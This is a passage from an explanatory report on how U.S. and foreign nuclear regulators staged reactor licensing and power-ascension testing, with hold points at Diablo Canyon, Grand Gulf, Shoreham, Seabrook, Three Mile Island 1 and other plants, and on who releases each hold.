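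The division lasted about a year. By late 1982 PG&E had brought in the engineering company Bechtel and begun rechecking the earthquake resistance of every safety-related part of the plant, and the reviewers could no longer separate the two batches. The commissioners then chose to decide in three steps: fuel loading and cold tests, low-power tests, and full power. Before taking even the first step, they wanted the whole review to be far enough along for them to be confident that no other significant error remained.

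The first two decisions together authorized the same activities as the September 1981 license. The NRC had therefore split one regulator-released hold into two, adding a second between fuel loading and the first chain reaction. A reactor starts to become radioactive with that first reaction, so it is sensible to stop and review again just before it.

In March 1983 Palladino gave Congress a schedule that estimated a low-power decision in May and a full-power decision in June. The NRC did not let the plant run at low power until April 1984. By then an appeal board had accepted the design work, with a condition on one of the cooling-water systems, as Palladino explained to a critic of the decision. The restored license took effect on 19 April, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), two years and seven months after the NRC first issued it.

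A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, then blocked full-power operation for seven weeks before lifting its order at the end of October, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The remaining dispute was whether the NRC should have held a hearing on how an earthquake might complicate an evacuation. The full court agreed in 1985 to rehear part of the case, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, but left the full-power license in force. It sided with the NRC 5 to 4 in April 1986. Judge Robert Bork put the chance of an earthquake and a nuclear accident in the same week during the plant's life at about one in 6.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Didn’t Need Diablo Quake Hearing, Court Says*. His figure assumes the two events would coincide only by chance, so it doesn't address critics' fear that an earthquake would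 cause the accident.

### Grand Gulf: a faulty rulebook and unready operators

Mississippi Power & Light received a license on 16 June 1982 to run its Grand Gulf plant at up to 191 megawatts of heat, or 5 percent of full power, according to the NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Facility Operating License*. It received the full-power license 28 months later. The plant spent about six weeks of that time on its main series of low-power tests.

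In the winter of 1981 to 1982, before the first license, the NRC examined 30 prospective operators and only 16 passed. Palladino said this was a lower rate than normal, though the NRC judged those who passed to be qualified.

The larger trouble was in the plant's technical specifications, the part of a license that lists operating limits and the equipment checks staff must make. In October 1982, four months after the NRC issued the license, its regional office sent MP&L a letter recording what the company had to correct. The NRC later reported that MP&L rewrote its procedures for routine equipment checks. The company also had to request changes to the license wherever the specifications were wrong. One batch, which the NRC approved as the eighth amendment, mostly changed wording and names, but some of the changes brought the license into line with the plant as the company had built it.

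Grand Gulf had run briefly in August 1982. It started up again on 25 September 1983 and ran low-power tests until 8 November, when MP&L shut it down. The regional office had found another problem that month, with the operators, and the company put its licensed staff through a long recertification program. During the shutdown, MP&L and the NRC staff reread the technical specifications, which by then had twelve amendments, and each found more errors. On 2 March 1984 about 150 people from MP&L and its suppliers began a complete review, according to Palladino.

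The NRC then tightened the conditions for low-power operation under the plant's existing license. Denton told the commissioners that he had issued the order on 18 April, effective immediately, according to an NRC transcript. MP&L and the NRC staff agreed on two causes for the errors. MP&L said that the process of writing the specifications had been too informal on both sides, and that the plant's operators had not reviewed the text enough. The first criticism applied to the NRC too. It had approved a faulty document when it issued the low-power license, and errors were still turning up after it approved twelve amendments.

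Nuclear plants keep diesel generators to power their safety systems if the outside electricity supply fails. Davis (2018), in *Showdown at Shoreham*, traces the doubts about one make, Transamerica Delaval, to 1983, when a crankshaft broke in a generator at Shoreham. Grand Gulf had generators of the same make. In May 1984 the NRC staff calculated that losing all of Grand Gulf's diesels at 5 percent power would not add significantly to the risk, because the risk at that power was so small to begin with. At full power the generators had to be highly reliable. The staff still wanted more assurance at low power, since a rare natural event could cut the outside supply.

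This is how supporters hoped the two-stage license would work. A fault that would have been unacceptable at full power posed little danger at 5 percent, and the company had time to deal with it before the next decision. The record on the paperwork and the operators is more mixed. People found most of the specification errors by reading documents, which they could have done before anyone loaded fuel. But the second license gave the NRC a reason to keep asking questions and a date by which it needed answers.

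When the commissioners met to consider full power, Palladino apologized for starting late because they had been discussing possible enforcement action against Grand Gulf, according to an NRC transcript. The NRC issued the full-power license on 1 November 1984 (*Issuance of Facility Operating License NPF-29*, 1984).

### Shoreham: a step that nobody could take back

At Shoreham the equipment was mostly ready and the neighbors were not. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished the plant in 1984. Suffolk County and New York State had concluded that nobody could evacuate the crowded eastern end of Long Island in an accident, and they refused to write an emergency plan or to cooperate with LILCO's. Without an adequate plan the company could not have a full-power license. It could still ask for a low-power one, under the rules of 1982, and the NRC divided its testing into four phases:

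1. Phase I: fuel loading and the tests that come before a chain reaction.
2. Phase II: a first chain reaction with the reactor cold.
3. Phase III: heating the reactor to normal temperature and pressure, at about 1 percent of rated power.
4. Phase IV: tests between 1 and 5 percent.

On 21 November 1984 the commissioners authorized Phases I and II, and LILCO loaded fuel in January. On 14 June 1985 they authorized Phases III and IV.

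The county and the governor, Mario Cuomo, sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and to update the study when circumstances change significantly. In its 1977 study, the NRC had weighed the harm from running Shoreham against the benefit of its electricity. The county and Cuomo argued that because the plant was now unlikely ever to sell electricity, the NRC had to update the study before letting LILCO contaminate it. The NRC answered that no plant is ever certain to get a full-power license, and that the county and the state had created the changed circumstances themselves by refusing to plan.

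In *Cuomo v. NRC*, decided on 3 July 1985, the D.C. Circuit refused to block the license because the challengers had not shown that the possible denial of full-power operation required a new study. The NRC issued the license the same day. LILCO began its tests on 7 July, finished them on 8 October, and ran a second test program in August 1986.

The D.C. Circuit returned to the case in March 1987 and dismissed it without deciding who was right, because a ruling could no longer prevent the harm the challengers had sued over. According to the court's opinion, *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), LILCO had already irradiated the core and the cooling water, and lawyers for both sides conceded that any further effects would range from "minor" to "virtually zero."

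The NRC had a reasonable point about self-created circumstances, because local governments that could force a new study simply by refusing to cooperate would have a veto that Congress had not given them. But that point is about who was to blame. It doesn't settle whether irradiating a plant with poor prospects was a good idea, and after the tests no court had a practical reason to decide that question. Anyone who objects to the first step of a staged process has to win before it happens. At Shoreham, opponents had less than three weeks between the commissioners' second order and the license.

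In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a company could write its own emergency plan, on the assumption that state and local officials would cooperate in a real emergency. On that basis the commissioners voted 4 to 0 in April 1989 to give Shoreham a full-power license, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. By then LILCO had agreed not to use the license until its shareholders voted on a deal with New York State. The state would pay $1 for the plant, and in return the company could raise its electricity rates every year for ten years. The deal went through, and Shoreham never ran above 5 percent of full power.

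#### The cost of a short run

LILCO's two test programs must have produced less energy than the reactor would have in six days at full power. The six-day figure assumes that it ran at 5 percent for every hour of the first program and for all of August 1986, but much of the testing took place at 1 percent or less.

Even so, the new owner, the Long Island Power Authority, had to dismantle Shoreham as a radioactive site, which took from June 1992 to August 1994. Davis, who writes for the American Nuclear Society and has little sympathy for the plant's opponents, puts the cost at about $181.5 million, compared with about $5.6 billion to build the plant. He doesn't say how much of the dismantling cost was due to radioactivity, but the low-power tests probably caused most of it, because a plant that had never run would have had no contaminated metal or concrete to remove.

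Even so, the physical damage was modest. The authority sent the slightly irradiated fuel to the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner could use it. The NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1995) reports that large parts of the thick radiation-absorbing wall around the reactor contained too much iron-55 and tritium to stay on the site under the usual limit, an average of 5,000 disintegrations per minute per 100 square centimeters. The NRC raised the limit for these two isotopes to 200,000, and the authority left those parts in place. After its contractor checked the site during four visits, the NRC proposed to release it for any use.

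Opponents of the 1988 rule objected to irradiating a plant that might never open, and the cost of dismantling Shoreham later showed they were right. If LILCO had stopped after Phase I, before the first chain reaction, it would have had unused fuel and an uncontaminated reactor to sell.

### Seabrook: a limit that the crew treated as advice

A 1988 emergency-planning rule removed an obstacle to a low-power license for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, and the plant had that license by the summer of 1989. On 22 June, with the reactor at 3 percent power, its staff ran one of the natural circulation tests that the NRC had begun to require after Three Mile Island.

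The test procedure required the crew to shut the reactor down if the water level in the pressurizer fell to 17 percent. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the cooling system at the right pressure, and its level falls when water elsewhere in the system cools and contracts. About seven minutes into the test, a valve that releases steam to the condenser stuck open, which cooled the water too much. The approximate times below come from the New Hampshire Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989), an inquiry the governor had requested.

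| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:19 | Operators switch off the main pumps |
| 12:27 | The crew notices that the pressurizer level is falling |
| 12:29 | The shift supervisor tells the test director that the level is nearing "your limit"; it reaches 17 percent and he keeps the reactor running |
| 12:31 | The crew finds the stuck valve and closes it; the level has dropped to 14.5 percent |
| 12:32 | An NRC inspector tells the startup manager that the procedure calls for a shutdown |
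| 12:34 | NRC inspectors tell the test director and the assistant operations manager the same thing |
| 12:36 | The supervisor shuts the reactor down because pressure is rising toward a separate limit; the level has recovered to 21 percent |

The event put nobody in danger. Engineers had set the limit at 17 percent because the test would yield no useful data below it. The plant's full-power procedures call for a shutdown only at 5 percent. NRC investigators judged that the crew had handled the stuck valve properly apart from ignoring the limit. The NRC's first notice, *Manual Reactor Trip During Natural Circulation Testing* (1989), didn't mention the limit, although three NRC officials had watched the test from the control room.

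#### Why nobody acted

The shift supervisor knew that the level had passed the limit, but he took the limit as a guideline that marked the end of useful measurements. The test director and startup manager understood that it was binding. They could have ended the test and recommended a shutdown, but they deferred to the supervisor. Several senior managers in the room had the authority to overrule him, but none knew the limit until the NRC told one of them.

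Poor preparation explains much of this. The test director briefed the operators one at a time that morning, and the crew did not go over the test together shortly beforehand. The attorney general's office also pointed to the 57 people in the control room, a record for the plant. Its interviews suggested that the staff felt "on show" and were reluctant to do anything out of the ordinary. Neither the NRC nor the company listed the crowd as a cause, so its effect is the least certain part of the explanation.

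Before the test in which the valve stuck, the staff had signed off the steam valves as ready even though a request to test the movement of one was still open, according to the company's slides from a public meeting that September (published in NRC 1989).

The crew may have broken an unimportant rule and handled the real problem well, but it didn't know whether the rule was important. Staged operation depends on staff treating limits set in advance as binding, even when they don't see the purpose, and the same staff would later judge most of the test results on the way to full power. Low power was a good stage at which to learn that they didn't yet work this way, because the reactor would have had far more decay heat in a full-power test.

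#### A hold by agreement

The plant's operator, New Hampshire Yankee, promised the NRC within hours that it would not restart without the agency's agreement, but then began to discuss when it might restart. In two telephone calls, on the evening of 22 June and the next morning, its managers thought they were showing the NRC that they had the matter under control, while the NRC officials on the calls thought the company was rushing to restart. The attorney general's office blamed both the company and the NRC. The NRC had never stated clearly what it expected, and it learned only in August, from the state's interviews, that the company had started an internal investigation nine minutes after the shutdown.

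On 23 June the regional office sent the company Confirmatory Action Letter 89-11. A letter of this kind records what a company has already agreed to do. The company had agreed to review the event, make any corrections needed before startup, and get the consent of the NRC's regional administrator, William Russell, before running the reactor again. The NRC had not ordered anything, and the company remained legally free to continue low-power tests. Roberts had wanted this approach at Diablo Canyon, where the commissioners chose to suspend the license instead. It worked at Seabrook, where the reactor stayed off for more than six months. In practice the regulator decided when the hold ended, because the company needed the NRC's next license and knew that the agency could issue an order at any time.

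The NRC also sent a special inspection team, which found several violations but concluded that the plant's safety had never been in question. The company relieved its vice president for nuclear production of his duties, saying that he had made unauthorized statements to the NRC about restarting. The attorney general's office couldn't confirm this. The colleagues it interviewed hadn't heard him say anything beyond his authority, and company policy hadn't required the president's approval for a restart.

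The company's plan of correction grew to 55 items. The company told its staff plainly that test limits were binding, required crews to practice complex tests on a simulator, and reworked all 12 steam valves. Its own review team checked each item before the NRC reviewed it. Russell gave his consent by letter on 9 January 1990. Bachmann (1990), a lawyer for the NRC staff, forwarded the letter to the appeal judges because the plant's opponents were still trying to reopen the licensing case over the test.

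#### Trips on the way up

Seabrook got its full-power license in March 1990, and NRC inspectors watched around the clock as the plant raised power. The reactor shut down unexpectedly twice. On 20 June, at 30 percent power, a protective lockout of the generator tripped the turbine and then the reactor. On 5 July, at 75 percent, the reactor shut down after two of the three switches that sense low oil pressure in the turbine's control system activated by mistake, according to the NRC's *Report No. 50-443/90-83* (1990). Both faults were in the machinery that makes electricity, which is used little or not at all at 5 percent power, so months of low-power testing would probably not have found them. The inspectors saw both shutdowns and reported no violations.

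The crew repeated the natural circulation test on 29 July, 78 minutes after a planned shutdown from 100 percent power. Water was circulating steadily by itself within 11 minutes, and the reactor stayed well within its limits. Based on the decay heat formula, the fuel was giving off less than 1 percent of full power, so there was less heat to remove than in the failed test at 3 percent. But the core now held fission products from weeks of running at much higher power, which testing at low power was meant to avoid.

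## The tests between 5 and 100 percent power, and who releases each hold point

Seabrook's power increase in 1990 followed a pattern the NRC had recommended since November 1973, when it first issued Regulatory Guide 1.68 on startup tests. The guide recommends power levels at which the crew should stop and study the results. The NRC revised it in 1977, 1978, 2007 and 2013, and the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list updated in February 2026, gives the 2013 version as the latest. NRC staff found no problems with the guide's technical content, but in 2023 they decided to merge it with related guides and update its references to international standards.

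The full-power license is normally the last approval an American owner needs. But regulators have kept some of the later decisions for themselves in a few American cases, and routinely do so in some other countries.

### What the crew tests at each level

The low-power tests check the core against the designers' calculations and try out equipment that can only be tested when the reactor is hot. The crew measures how strongly the control rods slow the chain reaction. Engineers use the results to confirm that the rods could shut the reactor down at any time in the life of the core, even if the strongest rod stuck outside it. They also map how neutrons are distributed across the core, because an unexpected pattern can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong place. The crew measures how fast the rods go in, tests the relief valves at working temperature, and checks the radiation monitors against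 laboratory samples. The owner should approve all these results before raising the power further.

The NRC recommends doing the major tests above 5 percent power at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. At each level, the crew checks how the chain reaction responds to a change in power, how evenly the core makes heat, whether the water chemistry is right, and whether the plant computer receives correct readings. It also varies the electrical output and watches how the plant responds. The NRC assigns other tests to particular levels and recommends doing the rest at the lowest practical power.

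| Power level | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Effect of temperature and boron on the chain reaction; strength of the control rods; natural circulation |
| 10 to 20 percent | Loss of the turbine generator and all outside power at the same moment |
| 25 percent | Opening and closing of relief, turbine and steam isolation valves |
| 50 percent | One strong control rod fully inserted; loss of a heater that warms the incoming water (repeated at 90 percent) |
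| 75 to 85 percent | Control of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons |
| 100 percent | Turbine trip; closure of all main steam isolation valves; loss of the full electrical load |

### Four of the tests in detail

**Reactivity coefficients.** Engineers describe how far a reactor is from a steady chain reaction with a quantity called reactivity,

ρ = (k − 1) / k,

where k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Reactivity is zero when the reactor is critical. Because the departures are tiny, engineers count them in units of one hundred-thousandth, abbreviated pcm. A reactivity coefficient is the change in ρ that follows when something else changes by one unit, such as the water temperature by one degree.

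At low power the crew can measure the temperature coefficient almost directly. It keeps the control rods still, warms the water a few degrees and records the change in reactivity. If the water warms by 3 degrees Celsius and reactivity falls by 30 pcm, the coefficient is −10 pcm per degree. (The fuel warms along with the water, so engineers subtract its small contribution.)

The result depends on how much boron the water contains. Operators of pressurized-water reactors dissolve boron in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons. When the water warms and expands, it carries some boron out of the core, which partly cancels the braking effect of the less dense water. A new core needs a lot of boron, so the braking effect is weakest when the reactor is new. The NRC therefore wants the coefficient checked over the whole range of temperatures and boron concentrations at which the reactor may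 first go critical.

At higher power the crew measures a related quantity, the change in reactivity for each percent of power. If the design value is −10 pcm per percent, operators must add 250 pcm to go from 50 to 75 percent, by withdrawing rods or diluting the boron. If the reactor reached 75 percent after only 150 pcm, the true coefficient would be −6, and the core would resist a rise in power less than the designers had assumed. A disturbance that added 60 pcm would then raise power by about 10 percentage points instead of 6. The difference would matter a great deal in an accident analysis, although a crew running the plant steadily might hardly notice it.

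A plant normally powers its pumps from its own generator or the grid. In the loss-of-offsite-power test, the crew cuts off both at once. The reactor must shut down, the diesel generators must start and power the safety equipment, and the crew must remove the decay heat without the main pumps. Some newer designs have no emergency diesels for this purpose and must cope with a complete loss of alternating current.

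The NRC recommends 10 to 20 percent power for this test. Crews usually can't connect the generator to the grid much below 10 percent, so a test at 3 percent would leave out part of the event. Decay heat is still small at 15 percent. By the Way-Wigner formula, a 3,400-megawatt reactor that has run at 15 percent for two weeks gives off about 4 megawatts of heat one hour after shutdown, compared with about 28 megawatts after two weeks at full power.

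Some fission products decay over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. If power falls slightly in the top half of a large core, xenon keeps forming there from the earlier fissions, but fewer neutrons are present to destroy it. Power in the top half therefore falls further, while power in the bottom half rises. Some hours later the pattern reverses, and power can swing between top and bottom in a cycle of about a day, even though the reactor's total power hardly changes.

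At 75 to 85 percent power, the crew shows that it can control these swings. The criteria must allow for how the core will behave as its fuel ages. An owner may replace or supplement this test with results from a plant of essentially identical design. Most of the program doesn't allow this substitution, because much of it is meant to find mistakes in how a particular plant was built.

In the full load rejection test, the crew opens the breakers that connect the generator to the grid while the reactor is at 100 percent power. The turbine loses its load and speeds up, so its valves must cut off the steam within moments. In a plant of Vogtle 3's size, the reactor is still making about 3,400 megawatts of heat, and the steam has to go straight to the condenser or out through relief valves while power comes down. The NRC asks owners to open the breakers in whatever way would produce the highest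 credible turbine speed, with the plant's electrical system set up as in ordinary operation.

A plant therefore reaches full power before anyone has tested how it responds to losing its full load. Until that test, the owner relies on valve tests at 25 percent power, smaller load changes at each level, and calculations checked against those results.

### Predictions, limits and untested equipment

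Engineers predict the plant's response before each of these tests. The NRC asks them to use realistic values, such as measured flow rates and valve times, instead of the pessimistic assumptions used in accident analyses. Suppose an accident analysis assumes a valve takes five seconds to close, but the real valve takes three. The pressure will probably rise less than in the analysis even if the computer model contains a serious mistake. A prediction based on three seconds would expose the mistake. When the measured response matches a realistic prediction, engineers have some grounds to trust the same model for accidents that they can't safely stage.

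Each written procedure also sets acceptance criteria before the test. The plant's designers help set these criteria, which allow for measurement error. The owner should have the startup procedures ready for NRC inspectors about 60 days before fuel loading. An early copy makes it easier to notice if someone loosens a limit after seeing a result, although the owner can still revise its procedures.

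Owners of boiling-water reactors, in which the cooling water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel, have commonly sorted their acceptance criteria into two levels:

- **Level 1** covers quantities that the design of the plant depends on, such as a pressure that must not exceed the value in the safety analysis. If a result misses a Level 1 criterion, the crew must put the plant in a suitable hold condition and keep it there until engineers have resolved the problem. The crew then repeats the test.
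- **Level 2** covers expected performance, such as how smoothly a control system settles after a change. A miss leads engineers to investigate the measurement and the calculation behind the prediction, but the climb can usually continue.

In January 1985, the owner of a boiling-water reactor in Washington State told the NRC that the unit had finished its tests through the sixth test condition and met every Level 1 criterion (*Washington Nuclear Plant*, 1985). The company was still reviewing the detailed results of the tests after the third condition. So it checked the binding criteria as power increased and finished the full review later.

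Having two levels lets a crew take every miss seriously without stopping for each one. But somebody has to decide in advance which limits are binding, and the staff have to know which ones those are. The crew at Seabrook, a different type of reactor, got this wrong in 1989 when it treated a mandatory shutdown limit as advice.

#### Keeping the next step within bounds

The NRC's *Initial Plant Test Program* (1996), a draft of the manual that the agency's reviewers use, makes the rule against relying entirely on untested equipment more specific. As far as practicable, the owner should finish testing every system that prevents or limits accidents before the plant goes above 25 percent power. The qualification is needed because closing all the steam isolation valves at full flow is on the list of tests for 100 percent. The owner should also run no test under conditions that the plant's safety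 analysis doesn't cover.

The NRC also recommends that each step raise the power level that triggers automatic shutdown. Before raising power, the crew sets this trigger no more than 20 percent above the next test level. Engineers then extrapolate core measurements to that setting to find the highest heat output per foot of fuel rod and the margin before a layer of steam would form around a rod and let it overheat.

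For example, suppose the hottest foot of fuel makes 6 kilowatts at 50 percent power, the next level is 75 percent, and the trip is set at 90 percent. If the pattern of heat in the core stays the same, that foot would make 6 × 90/50 = 10.8 kilowatts when the reactor trips. Before raising power, engineers compare 10.8 kilowatts, not the 9 kilowatts expected at 75 percent, with the fuel's limit, because 90 percent is the highest power the reactor should reach if something goes wrong during the next step.

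### Who approves the results

The NRC asks owners of pressurized-water reactors to set hold points at least at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power. Owners of boiling-water reactors should set them at suitable combinations of power and water flow. At each hold point, people the owner designated evaluate and approve the results, and the owner's management approves the move to the next level, so the owner releases every one of these holds itself. The test team also considers unexpected behavior of the core and any effect on radiation doses or releases.

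The startup of Nine Mile Point 2, a boiling-water reactor in New York State, had seven stages, from fuel loading in the open reactor vessel to a 100-hour run at full power, according to the plant's safety report, *Initial Test Program* (2016). The Station Superintendent, who was in charge of the plant, controlled the power increases, and a Power Ascension Manager under him coordinated the tests. Engineers from General Electric, which supplied the reactor, helped run the tests and document whether the company's equipment met the criteria.

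Before fuel loading, a committee drawn from the owner, the builder and General Electric approved the test results. Its chairman, the Startup Manager, answered to the Station Superintendent for the conduct of the tests and to the Project Director for work supporting the budget and schedule. Someone in that position has good reasons to find problems early, since they cost more later, but also a reason to accept a doubtful result when a delay would be expensive.

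#### Guidance, law and inspection

Regulatory Guide 1.68 is guidance, so owners may use other methods if they can show the NRC that those methods satisfy its regulations. The regulations themselves are binding and require a test program with written procedures and acceptance limits. Owners must describe their test plans in the safety report they submit for a license. The NRC can treat a departure from the guide as a violation only if the owner has made the guide part of the commitments on which its license rests.

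Before the NRC issues a license, its reviewers follow the agency's manual and check that the owner's plan provides for someone to approve the data at each power level before the plant goes higher. The agency therefore approves in advance how the company will approve its own results. As the plant raises power, the NRC relies on resident inspectors, who work there full time and can walk into the control room, and on inspectors who come from the regional office for particular tests.

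Inspectors read selected procedures, watch parts of the tests, and confirm that the owner has either accepted the results for good reason or started corrections. They also independently analyze selected results that matter to safety. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections*, which covers the reactor design built at Vogtle, includes the first three of these tasks. The NRC also warns owners that an inspector's review of a procedure is not approval.

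There is a reasonable case for letting the owner release the holds. The crew and its engineers know the plant best and can judge a test result within hours. A company that needs no permission also can't blame the regulator for a bad decision. The NRC wants the power increase to be steady, because a plant that takes too long may have a design problem or a weak organization. An agency that had to approve three or more steps at every plant would need enough specialists on call to avoid causing delays.

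The weakness is that the owner judges evidence about its own plant while losing money every day the plant isn't selling electricity. Inspectors help, and the NRC can order a shutdown. But the owner can continue after a doubtful test without persuading anyone first, and the NRC can't object until it notices the problem.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1985 to 1986

The NRC chose a stricter arrangement for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Unit 1 was shut for refueling when Unit 2 melted down in March 1979, and the agency ordered it to stay shut. In May 1985 the commissioners voted 4 to 1 to lift the order (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Approves TMI-1 Restart*, 1985). The state and other objectors wanted more safety hearings, but a federal appeals court voted 10 to 2 not to hear their appeal (Los Angeles Times, *Power Plant Restart OKd*).

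The owner proposed a schedule of tests, and the NRC staff agreed to it. The schedule had six hold points controlled by Region I, the agency's regional office. The main steps below come from the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1986), which reviewed the company's performance during the restart.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 October 1985 | First criticality, then natural circulation and other low-power tests |
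| 9 October | Generator connected to the grid |
| 19 October | Deliberate loss of the main water supply to the steam generators at 40 percent power, which trips the reactor |
| Late October to 24 November | 48 percent, for operator training and checks for leaks in the steam generators |
| 24 November to 27 December | 75 percent; an unplanned trip on 1 December |
| 27 December | NRC releases the plant to go to full power; it reaches only 88 percent |
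| 2 January 1986 | Final tests, beginning with a planned reactor trip at 88 percent |
| 4 January | Unplanned trip at 22 percent; the plant then reaches full power |

Eighty-five days passed between first criticality and the release to full power. NRC inspectors watched every scheduled test that disturbed the plant, such as a deliberate trip, and parts of the steady-state tests. They reviewed all of the company's test data and how it had resolved each failure to meet a test requirement. The owner's acceptance group also reviewed the data, so the regulator's judgment supplemented the owner's.

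The NRC spent 3,936 inspection hours at the plant over 17 weeks, equivalent to roughly six people working full time. A senior regional manager served on site as restart director, and inspectors with experience of the same type of reactor provided coverage 12 to 24 hours a day.

#### What the inspectors found

The inspectors rated the startup tests in their highest category and thought the crew was well prepared. Most of the faults they reported were in how people worked. For instance, maintenance workers sometimes behaved as if the reactor were still shut down. Workers putting up a scaffold accidentally tripped an emergency feedwater pump, putting it out of action for several hours. Mechanics injected a sealing compound into leaking joints without first considering the stress on the bolts, and some of the compound later ended up in a steam generator. No one at the company considered its effects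 there until NRC staff asked.

The most worrying case involved the relief valve on the pressurizer, the same kind of valve that had stuck open at Unit 2 in 1979. Staff failed to complete a routine test of it because they did part of the test incorrectly. They recorded the failure on sheets and then threw the sheets away. Anyone who relied only on the plant's files would have missed the failure, but the NRC found out because its staff became involved early. The agency considered the disposal of the sheets out of character for the company's record-keeping, and found in its review that the instructions for such sheets were poor.

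At meetings about the sixth and last hold, the agency's staff noted an "apparent attitude of shortsighted analysis of events." In some cases the company took suitable precautions only after the staff pressed it to. The technical problems turned out to be manageable, and the company solved them.

It's hard to say how much of this benefit came from the holds and how much from the inspectors. Six inspectors could have found the scaffold, the sealing compound and the missing sheets without the authority to stop the power increase. But the holds did require the company to discuss its problems with the NRC before each new step. They seem to have caused little unplanned delay, because the program finished within a few days of its schedule. However, the schedule already allowed time for caution, with about a month at 48 percent power and another at 75.

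The release to full power also did not get the plant to 100 percent right away. Deposits in the steam generators had raised their water level, and the plant could not go past 88 percent even after the owner raised the level limit. The company had expected this. An NRC inspection report records that the same limit had restricted the climb at about 71 percent on 2 December, and that the crew stopped at four points to collect data on it. After the trips on 2 and 4 January, most of the deposits had apparently cleared, and the plant reached 100 percent. Both unplanned trips began in the steam and electrical equipment, as Seabrook's would in 1990.

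Three Mile Island Unit 1 closed in 2019, and its owner later sought to reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. The NRC's *Crane Clean Energy Center/Three Mile Island Unit 1 Restart Inspection Plan* describes inspections to support another NRC decision on whether the reactor may resume power operation.

### Raising the limit on an old reactor

The owner of a plant that has reached full power can later ask the NRC to raise the plant's power limit, a change called a power uprate. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006) describes three kinds. Measuring the reactor's heat more accurately can justify an increase of less than 2 percent, because the owner needs a smaller allowance for error. A "stretch" uprate adds up to about 7 percent, usually without major changes to the plant. An extended uprate can add as much as 20 percent and usually requires significant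 changes to the equipment that turns steam into electricity.

For an extended uprate, the NRC expects the owner to identify every test from the plant's original startup program run at 80 percent power or more, and any lower-power test whose result the uprate would invalidate. The owner must then repeat each of these tests or justify leaving it out. Reviewers consider whether similar plants have already made the same change, whether the higher power introduces new physical effects, and whether the computer models still apply to the modified plant.

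Owners often prefer to justify leaving out large tests, because a test such as a deliberate load rejection stresses the equipment and costs several days of sales. In April 2005 the Tennessee Valley Authority sent the NRC an expanded case for omitting the large tests from its uprate at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

An uprate is much like giving an existing AI model new tools. In both cases the system is mostly the same, but its earlier test results no longer cover everything it can do. For uprates, the NRC presumes that any test near the old power limit needs repeating, and leaves it to the owner to argue otherwise.

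#### Steam dryers

Damage to steam dryers made the NRC more cautious about large uprates of boiling-water reactors. The dryer is a metal structure at the top of the reactor vessel that removes droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. It doesn't cool the fuel, but loose pieces of it could travel down a steam line and keep an isolation valve from closing. The faster steam flow after an uprate can make the pipes resonate and shake the dryer until it cracks. The dryer at Quad Cities 2 in Illinois broke within months of an uprate in 2002, after decades of service at the old power level.

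The NRC now recommends that crews monitor vibration as power rises. If the data suggest that a part might reach its structural limit, the crew must reduce power and engineers must recalculate the loads before power is raised again. The NRC can also write stages into the license. When it approved a 20 percent uprate for Vermont Yankee in March 2006, the license required the operator, Entergy, to hold power for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the old limit. At each level the company collected readings from strain gauges on the steam pipes, inspected the plant and sent the NRC its evaluation of the steam dryer. It then had to wait 96 hours after the agency confirmed receipt before raising power again.

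This arrangement falls between a hold the company releases itself and one the regulator releases. Entergy didn't need the NRC's approval to continue, but the agency had four days at each hold to study the evidence and could have stopped the power increase. Three stages of 24 hours and three waits of 96 hours add up to at least 15 days. The company knew this minimum delay in advance, and a slow review couldn't hold the plant indefinitely. But an overloaded regulator could let the time run out without looking closely.

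### Holds released by regulators in Canada, France and Finland

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), wrote four hold points into the license for rebuilding the Darlington plant, near Toronto. Ontario Power Generation shut Unit 2 in October 2016, replaced the reactor's main parts and returned it to service in June 2020. The company needed the CNSC's consent before loading fuel, before ending the "guaranteed shutdown state" that prevents a chain reaction, before going above 1 percent power, and before going above 35 percent. For each hold point, it submitted documents showing that it had finished the required work and tests, and CNSC staff checked them. The commissioners delegated the releases to a senior official, so the company did not need a new hearing each time.

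Two of the four hold points come before any chain reaction, and the last comes at 35 percent power. The CNSC put its decisions near the start, where a mistake is easiest to reverse, and left increases above 35 percent to the company. Most of the 44 months went to rebuilding the reactor, so the total is a poor measure of how long the approvals took.

France used later hold points at Flamanville 3, a large pressurized-water reactor of the EPR design in Normandy. In May 2024 the French nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, authorized the electricity company EDF to load fuel and begin startup tests. EDF still needed the authority's agreement before first criticality and before exceeding 25 percent and then 80 percent power. The reactor went critical in September 2024, began supplying the grid in December 2024, and reached full power in December 2025.

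Flamanville 3 took 19 months to go from fuel loading to full power, compared with the three months that American owners have typically allowed for startup testing. It was the first reactor of its design in France and was shut down for several months in 2025, so the holds should not be blamed for the difference.

Finland's Olkiluoto 3 is also an EPR. Its owner, TVO, needed permission from the Finnish radiation and nuclear safety authority, STUK, before first criticality, and STUK also controlled the power increases during the tests. The reactor went critical in December 2021, reached full power at the end of September 2022 and began regular production in April 2023. Soon after it reached full power, workers found cracks in the impellers of the pumps that feed water to the steam generators, a problem that neither TVO nor STUK had caught during the power increases.

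The cases differ in who holds the power to say yes, and also in where on the climb that person has to say it.

| Case | Hold points | Who releases them | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New American plant, under Regulatory Guide 1.68 | About 25, 50 and 75 percent | The owner's designated staff | Owners typically plan at least 3 months from fuel loading to the end of the tests |
| Three Mile Island 1, restart, 1985 | Six, the last before full power | NRC regional office | 85 days from first criticality to the release to full power |
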